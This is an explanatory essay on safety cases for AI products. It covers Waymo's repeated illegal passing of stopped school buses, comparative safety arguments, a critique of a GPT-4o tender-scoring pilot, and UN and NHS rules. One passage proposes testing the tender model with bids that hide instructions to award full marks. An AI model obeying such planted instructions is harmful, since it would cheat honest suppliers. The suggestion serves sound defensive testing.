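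If everyone were safer with self-driving cars, including at red lights, the other conditions would matter less. Negligence would still determine who pays compensation, but it would be a poor reason to keep the cars off the road. Following standards would reveal little about past safety, though it would still help to prevent a bad update. Questions of fairness would remain if one group's risk fell by 90% and another's by 5%, but even the second group would be at greater risk if human drivers returned.

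### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the fault affected software released between 20 August and early November. No collisions had occurred.

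Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more violations that month, after Waymo said it had made changes to fix the problem. The district had documented 19 since the start of the school year. In one of them, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted by Government Technology. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and the company refused. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

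In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" but acknowledged that their behaviour should be better (*Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses*). Children at school buses make up a tiny share of the people walking near Waymo's cars, so the figure for all pedestrians doesn't show how safe the cars are for those children.

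More incidents followed in January 2026. In one, in Austin, a Waymo stopped for a school bus while other vehicles drove past the bus. A remote worker, prompted by the car's software to check whether the bus had its signals on, wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus too (The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026)). The software update alone might not have prevented this, because the human backup made the error. Audacy reports another incident in Austin on 25 March.

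On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, and also mentions six violations in Atlanta. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't issue a citation for every violation.

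People also pass school buses illegally, as other drivers did in the January incident. Researchers can't test Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers without knowing how many stopped buses its cars and people each encountered.

Even if Waymo's record was better, its refusal to pause is hard to judge. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If a pause had shifted 100,000 miles a month to human drivers, it would have caused about three extra injury crashes over a ten-month school year, most of them probably minor. The benefit of a pause depends on how likely an illegal pass is to hit a child. Nineteen passes without a collision are consistent with a probability anywhere from near zero to 15%. Given how severe such a crash could be, a temporary pause during bus hours seems a reasonable precaution, but the evidence doesn't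 justify stopping the cars at other times.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

Many people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked about 500 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some answered about self-driving cars and others about cars driven by people. Koopman and Widen report that the results suggested self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable, and a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

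The first of those demands corresponds to a rate ratio of 0.20 to 0.25, and the second to 0.01. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, which would meet the first demand but not the second. Waymo's data can't yet show whether its cars meet either demand for deaths.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) attribute the public's demand for much safer self-driving cars largely to two biases, which they found in three studies of more than 4,500 people. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only safer than the average driver seems less safe to them than driving themselves. People also tend to distrust algorithms, even when the algorithms perform as well as humans. On this view, meeting the public's demand would delay the cars and lead to more deaths.

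Some of the demand for extra safety is reasonable, however. A car that only matches the average for all drivers, including drunk and reckless ones, would drive less safely than most sober adults. This can justify asking for a moderate improvement on that average, but hardly a fivefold one.

Distrust of companies' figures can justify requiring a larger safety improvement, since a badly chosen baseline can by itself make a car look several times safer. People who demand a fivefold improvement may just want to be confident that there is some real improvement.

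Another defence is that robotaxis impose risk on pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, neither choose the ride nor benefit from it. In a 1969 paper in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from activities they don't choose. But human drivers also impose risk on pedestrians. If a robotaxi replaces a more dangerous human driver, pedestrians face less imposed risk than before, so this argument is a better reason to protect them from any increase in risk than to require a fivefold improvement.

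These surveys measure what people say about hypothetical cars, and a regulator needn't use the answers as a safety threshold. But public opinion affects safety even if it is biased, because a backlash could keep a very safe car off the road.

### Weighing different harms openly

Drug regulators have long had to compare different kinds of harm, because a medicine may prevent many heart attacks but cause a few fatal bleeds. One European method, PrOACT-URL, is named after its eight steps. The assessors define the problem and their objectives, list the alternatives, and estimate the consequences of each. They then weigh the trade-offs, describe the uncertainty, decide how much risk to tolerate, and check the decision against related ones.

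Automotive engineers have adapted the method to automated cars. In their version, the manufacturer completes the first six steps and gives a written record to the regulator, who completes the last two. The manufacturer keeps monitoring the cars after they go on sale and repeats the assessment if new problems appear. The engineers chose a medical model partly because drugs, like new cars, reach the market before anyone has seen their rarest effects.

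An invented example for one city shows how the comparison could work. The numbers are deaths and serious injuries per year.

| People harmed | Human drivers only | Robotaxis all day | Robotaxis except during school bus hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children at school buses | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Everyone else | 20 | 6 | 8 |

Pausing the robotaxis during school bus hours is better than using only human drivers, because it harms fewer people overall without harming more children. We can conclude this without deciding how much a child's injury matters compared with an adult's.

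Choosing between pausing the robotaxis and running them all day requires deciding how much an injury to a child at a school bus counts relative to other injuries. Running all day results in 0.5 more injuries among these children than pausing does, but two fewer among everyone else. The robotaxis should therefore run all day if all injuries count equally, and pause if an injury to one of these children counts more than four times as much as another injury.

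Koopman rejects this kind of weighting because it allows gains for one group to offset harm to another. He would set a minimum standard for each concern and require the cars to meet all of them. In the example, his rule against moving risk onto an identifiable group would forbid running the cars all day. But fixed limits involve value judgements too. If pausing were impossible, the same rule would leave the city with human drivers, who would cause 0.5 fewer injuries to children but 14 more to everyone else. Accepting that trade implies that a child's injury counts at least 28 times as much as anyone else's.

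A benefit-risk method can show where such judgements are needed, but people still have to make them, and it matters who those people are. In the version for cars, the manufacturer may ask a committee of its own staff to weigh the trade-offs before the regulator sees the result. Pedestrians and parents, who would bear some of the risk, are not guaranteed a place on the committee.

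## Building a safety case on a comparison

To show that an AI product causes less harm than a baseline, a company has to choose the baseline, the harms to count, the margin, and whether to give some people's injuries more weight. If it publishes only a final percentage, outsiders can't check those choices. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries set out their reasoning in a structured argument called a safety case.

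### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "these vans injure fewer people per mile than the vans they replace". The evidence includes records such as crash data, test results and audits. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a company that uses a good crash record in Phoenix to support a claim about Seattle has to argue that the record still applies in the rain.

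*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the claim must be about an outcome. A developer has to explain why the standards it followed and the tests it ran mean the system is safe enough, not just list them. Reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Usually the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead.

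In industries such as energy and petrochemicals, companies used to demonstrate safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this didn't make companies think hard enough about what else could go wrong. Safety cases were the alternative, but they can have the same fault. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who think safety cases give false assurance, and note that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners believe they do.

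The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British military Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. They treated the case as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

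### A comparative case for driverless vans

Suppose a delivery company's driverless vans have driven 20 million miles in one city, and the company wants to argue that they are safer than its human-driven vans. Its case might look like this.

| Step | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Use | Deliveries in one city, on streets with limits of 30 mph or less, except in snow |
| Baseline | The company's human-driven vans of the same model and age |
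| Reason for the baseline | The driverless vans will replace these vans, and both have the same brakes |
| Matching conditions | Human injury rate standardised for street type and time of day |
| Outcome and margin | Injuries to people outside the van, with the 95% interval for the rate ratio entirely below 1, for everyone and for pedestrians and cyclists separately |
| Evidence | 22 injuries, compared with 40 expected from human drivers |
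| Known objection | The company might miss minor injuries, so an outside auditor checks its records against police and insurance records for both groups |
| Finding that would withdraw the claim | 18 or more injuries in any block of 10 million miles |

If the company overworks its drivers, its human-driven vans may crash unusually often and make a poor baseline, so it should also report the injury rate of other firms' vans. The comparison counts only injuries to people outside the van because a driverless van has no driver to injure. Removing the driver from danger is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the software drives well, so the company should claim it separately.

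The overall rate ratio is 0.55, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.83 if we treat the human rate as exact, so the first claim passes. The vans injured 4 pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 10 expected. That ratio is 0.40, but the interval runs from 0.11 to 1.02, so the second claim narrowly fails. The company should drop the claim about pedestrians and cyclists until it has more evidence, rather than raise the limit to 1.05. Another 20 million miles at the same rates would bring the upper end of the interval down to 0.79.

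The withdrawal rule also involves a trade-off, because a lower injury limit would catch more real problems but cause more false alarms. In each block of 10 million miles, the vans would injure about 11 people at their current rate, and human drivers would injure 20. A limit of 18 gives a 3% chance of a false alarm in each block, and about a 70% chance of detecting within one block that the vans had become as dangerous as human drivers. Some findings, such as proof that the company had hidden crashes, should end the claim whatever the count.

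### When nobody knows the right answer

The van company can count injuries, but many AI products make judgements that nobody can mark as right or wrong. In January 2026, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the University of Ottawa published a framework that covers such products in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments and found that many claimed a system was "no worse" than a baseline without stating how well anyone had tested the baseline or how much worse would be too much. At most 10% connected their claims to monitoring after release.

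The framework sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and combines them into four reusable patterns. One is for hazards that developers discover during testing, and others are for updates and for numerical risk limits. The fourth is for comparisons without a known right answer. Its claim is that the AI is at least as safe as a named alternative at a stated task, and it calls for three kinds of measurement:

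- Predictability covers whether the AI gives the same answer when someone rewords the question, and whether it agrees with human experts.
- Capability covers how well it does controlled tasks that matter for safety, including keeping to its limits.
- Game-based tests have people or other AI systems interact with it, often to try to make it fail.

The developer then combines the results into one index, shows that the AI is not worse than the alternative by more than a set margin, and justifies the choice of alternative. The single index is a weak point because a tool that became more consistent but easier to trick could keep the same score. Setting a limit for each measure would be safer.

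### The tender example

Lee and colleagues apply this pattern to a pilot in government purchasing. Two people normally score each supplier's bid for a contract and settle their differences by discussion or by asking a third person. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two. The model received the bid and the scoring criteria, but the researchers didn't train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with people.

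They then tested both arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. Two people gave inconsistent results 3.0% of the time, and a person paired with the AI did so 2.8% of the time. The researchers had set a tolerance of 5%. Their evidence doesn't support their conclusion that departments can safely adopt the AI process.

The main problem, as the paper acknowledges, is that consistent judgments can still be wrong. Suppose two reviewers pass or fail each bid, and each reviewer gets 10% of bids wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of bids, which makes somebody look again, and are both wrong on 1%. If one reviewer is an AI that makes exactly the same mistakes as its human partner, they never disagree and are both wrong on 10%, so ten times as many errors go unnoticed.

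The measured improvement is also tiny, at 0.2 percentage points, or 0.4 of a case in 200. The paper mentions statistical tests but gives no counts or confidence interval for the gap. If each tender counted once, the interval would run from roughly 3.5 points less inconsistency with the AI to 3.1 points more. The published rates are averages, so each tender may have had several scores, which could narrow the interval.

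The 5% tolerance is higher than the 3.0% human rate. If it limits the AI pair's rate, the AI pair could be inconsistent two thirds more often than two people and still pass. If it limits the difference between the two rates, the AI pair's rate could reach 8%. Lee and colleagues seem to use it both ways. In their general pattern, the tolerance applies to the difference between the AI and the alternative. In the tender example, they report a difference of −0.2%, but the "observed differences" they test against the tolerance are 2.8%, which is the AI pair's rate.

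Even the claim that this rate is below 5% with 95% confidence is doubtful. If each tender counted once, 2.8% of 200 tenders would be between five and six inconsistent cases, and a process with a true rate of 5% would produce six or fewer about 12% of the time. Testing a stricter margin, such as the 20% relative margin in the Swedish mammography trial, would take far more data. To show that the AI pair was at most 20% more inconsistent than two people, the researchers would need about 13,000 tenders for each pair, or perhaps fewer if both pairs scored the same ones.

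The researchers' claim is also much broader than their evidence. They describe the AI process as at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the human one, and their definition of risk includes security and privacy. They say they measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' justifications, but they report figures only for inconsistency. They also leave out the argument for the baseline, on the grounds that procurement policy already accepts two human reviewers. But officials can accept a process that nobody has tested, and the researchers found this same gap in other people's safety cases.

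The researchers could improve the test by planting faults in the synthetic tenders, such as a missing insurance certificate or a total that doesn't add up. Because they would know where the faults were, they could count how many each pair missed. They should also plant hidden instructions telling the model to give a bid full marks. A dishonest supplier might try this, and a comparison that uses only honest bids can't show whether it would work.

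### Keeping a case valid after updates

The tender result applies to one version of GPT-4o with one set of instructions. Lee and colleagues point out that organisations often build on a model that another company controls and may change without notice. A department using such a model should ask the supplier to keep the version fixed, and should repeat the comparison before switching to a new version.

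In their pattern for planned updates, the developer follows a formal procedure for making and undoing changes, compares the new version with the old one, checks that performance indicators stay within preset limits, and records who approved the release. The new version passes the comparison if it shows "no statistically significant degradation", which is too weak a test.

Suppose a developer tests each version on a fresh sample of 1,000 cases, and four successive versions fail 20, 30, 44 and 60 cases. None of the three increases is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but failures have tripled. Comparing the last version with the first would show the decline. A developer should therefore compare each update with a fixed reference version as well as the previous one, and require the result to fall within a non-inferiority margin.

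Performance indicators can warn the company of problems between formal comparisons. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as the injuries in the van company's withdrawal rule. Leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses, so the company can notice a problem before 18 people are hurt.

The European Commission tested leading indicators on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a working paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These are good scores, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms could still be false. Leading indicators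 are also surrogate outcomes, so an update might reduce near misses without reducing injuries.

Developers can also decide in advance when a safety case expires. In an illustrative case for a general-purpose AI model, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of improvement in how people prompt the model and build tools around it, and for a limited amount of extra training, measured against the computing power used in the original training run. The developer must write a new case if either limit is exceeded. These limits are easier to enforce than a promise to review the case after any "significant" change.

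### The duty in the UN driving rules

The June 2026 UN rules for automated driving make the safety case a legal requirement in countries that apply them. They cover cars that drive themselves in at least some conditions without a person watching the road, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Supervised driving systems come under other rules.

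The manufacturer must describe the operating domain, identify hazards and show how it has reduced them. It tests the car in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and must show that its simulations are credible. It must also run a safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities that keep the car safe from design to retirement. Sidley notes that the draft required regular internal and independent audits of this system and let authorities demand demonstrations or further tests. According to minutes quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks.

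After release, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026) describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on trends. Consumer Reports also wants American regulators to require manufacturers to report mileage.

The rules combine a comparison (the careful-driver standard) with hazard control (the requirement that no unreasonable risk remain). EU law on fully automated vehicles also requires authorities to assess whether the manufacturer has dealt with the relevant hazards (EUR-Lex). It also suggests a fixed limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving, which is itself based on a comparison because it comes from accident data for existing vehicles. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, or about a third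 of the American rate.

Officials are still working out how to check these cases. In papers from autumn 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain identified requirements with no matching assessment method and assessments with no matching requirement. Japan raised the problem of cars in which a single AI model handles everything from seeing the road to deciding how to drive. Investigators may be unable to tell why such a car crashed, which makes it hard to argue that the manufacturer has controlled the hazard. The European Commission proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to another list from GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

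Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, safety cases in the United States could become "unreviewed self-attestations". NHTSA plans voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, but it is taking comments until July 2027.

### Aurora's and Waymo's safety cases

Some developers published the outline of a safety case long before the UN rules. Aurora, an American driverless-truck company, released its *Safety Case Framework* in 2021. Its main claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora divides this into five claims: the vehicles drive proficiently when everything works, stay safe when something breaks, improve as the company finds problems, withstand foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy organisation. It breaks each into more detailed claims.

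This is mainly an argument from hazard control, since none of the five claims compares the trucks with human drivers. That made sense for a company with no driverless record. Aurora said it had completed the case for its first route before it began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025. But the public framework contains the claims without most of the evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether Aurora proved them.

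Waymo uses both kinds of argument. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò and colleagues at the company, divides hazards into three layers: the car's equipment and software design, its behaviour on the road, and the daily running of the service. The goal is again the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo also compares its software with a computer model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in reconstructions of fatal crashes in which another road user caused the conflict, its software avoided 75% of the collisions and the model driver avoided 62.5%. The difference was two crashes out of 16, which is weak evidence that the software was better, though the model is a much stricter baseline than the average driver.

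Waymo can now add its record on public roads, which is far stronger evidence than those simulations. The UN's approach, which links the safety case to monitoring, would require a company to update its account of hazards as well as its crash rate. For example, when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, its injury rate barely changed, but its claim to have controlled that hazard was no longer true.

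### Clinical safety cases in England

England's health service requires safety cases for software much more ordinary than a driverless car's. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use it. Every manufacturer and user organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a log of hazards, and write a clinical safety case report.

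An AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes could leave out a drug allergy. To assess this hazard, the manufacturer estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, and uses a matrix to combine the two into a risk rating. The manufacturer might then highlight allergies on the screen, require the doctor to approve each note before saving it, and rate the remaining risk. The hospital has to consider its own conditions, such as doctors who are too rushed to read the draft. The manufacturer and the hospital both have to revisit their work when the software changes.

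These standards rely on hazard control and don't generally require a manufacturer to show that the tool's notes are more accurate than doctors' own. If doctors leave out one allergy in 100 and the tool leaves out two, the manufacturer could still rate the risk as acceptable after adding safeguards. If it can't reduce an unacceptable risk further, it may argue that the clinical benefits outweigh the risk, but to do so it needs some idea of what would happen without the tool.

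### Why most cases need both arguments

Rating hazards one at a time can hide their combined risk. If a hospital accepts 200 hazards in a new system, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously harming a patient during a visit, then together they would seriously harm a patient in about 1 visit in 500. The staff might also have missed a hazard or been too optimistic about a safeguard. Comparing visits with and without the system measures the combined effect, including harm from hazards nobody listed.

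But a comparison needs a record of use, so it can't justify the first release, and it reveals little about rare disasters. The van company's 20 million miles would look the same whether or not a hacker could take over the whole fleet. To rule that out, its engineers have to look for ways a hacker could get in, block them and test the result. For a new product, most of the case therefore has to come from hazard control and testing. As people use the product, the comparison can make up more of the case, but the company still has to search for hazards whenever it updates the product or moves it to new conditions.
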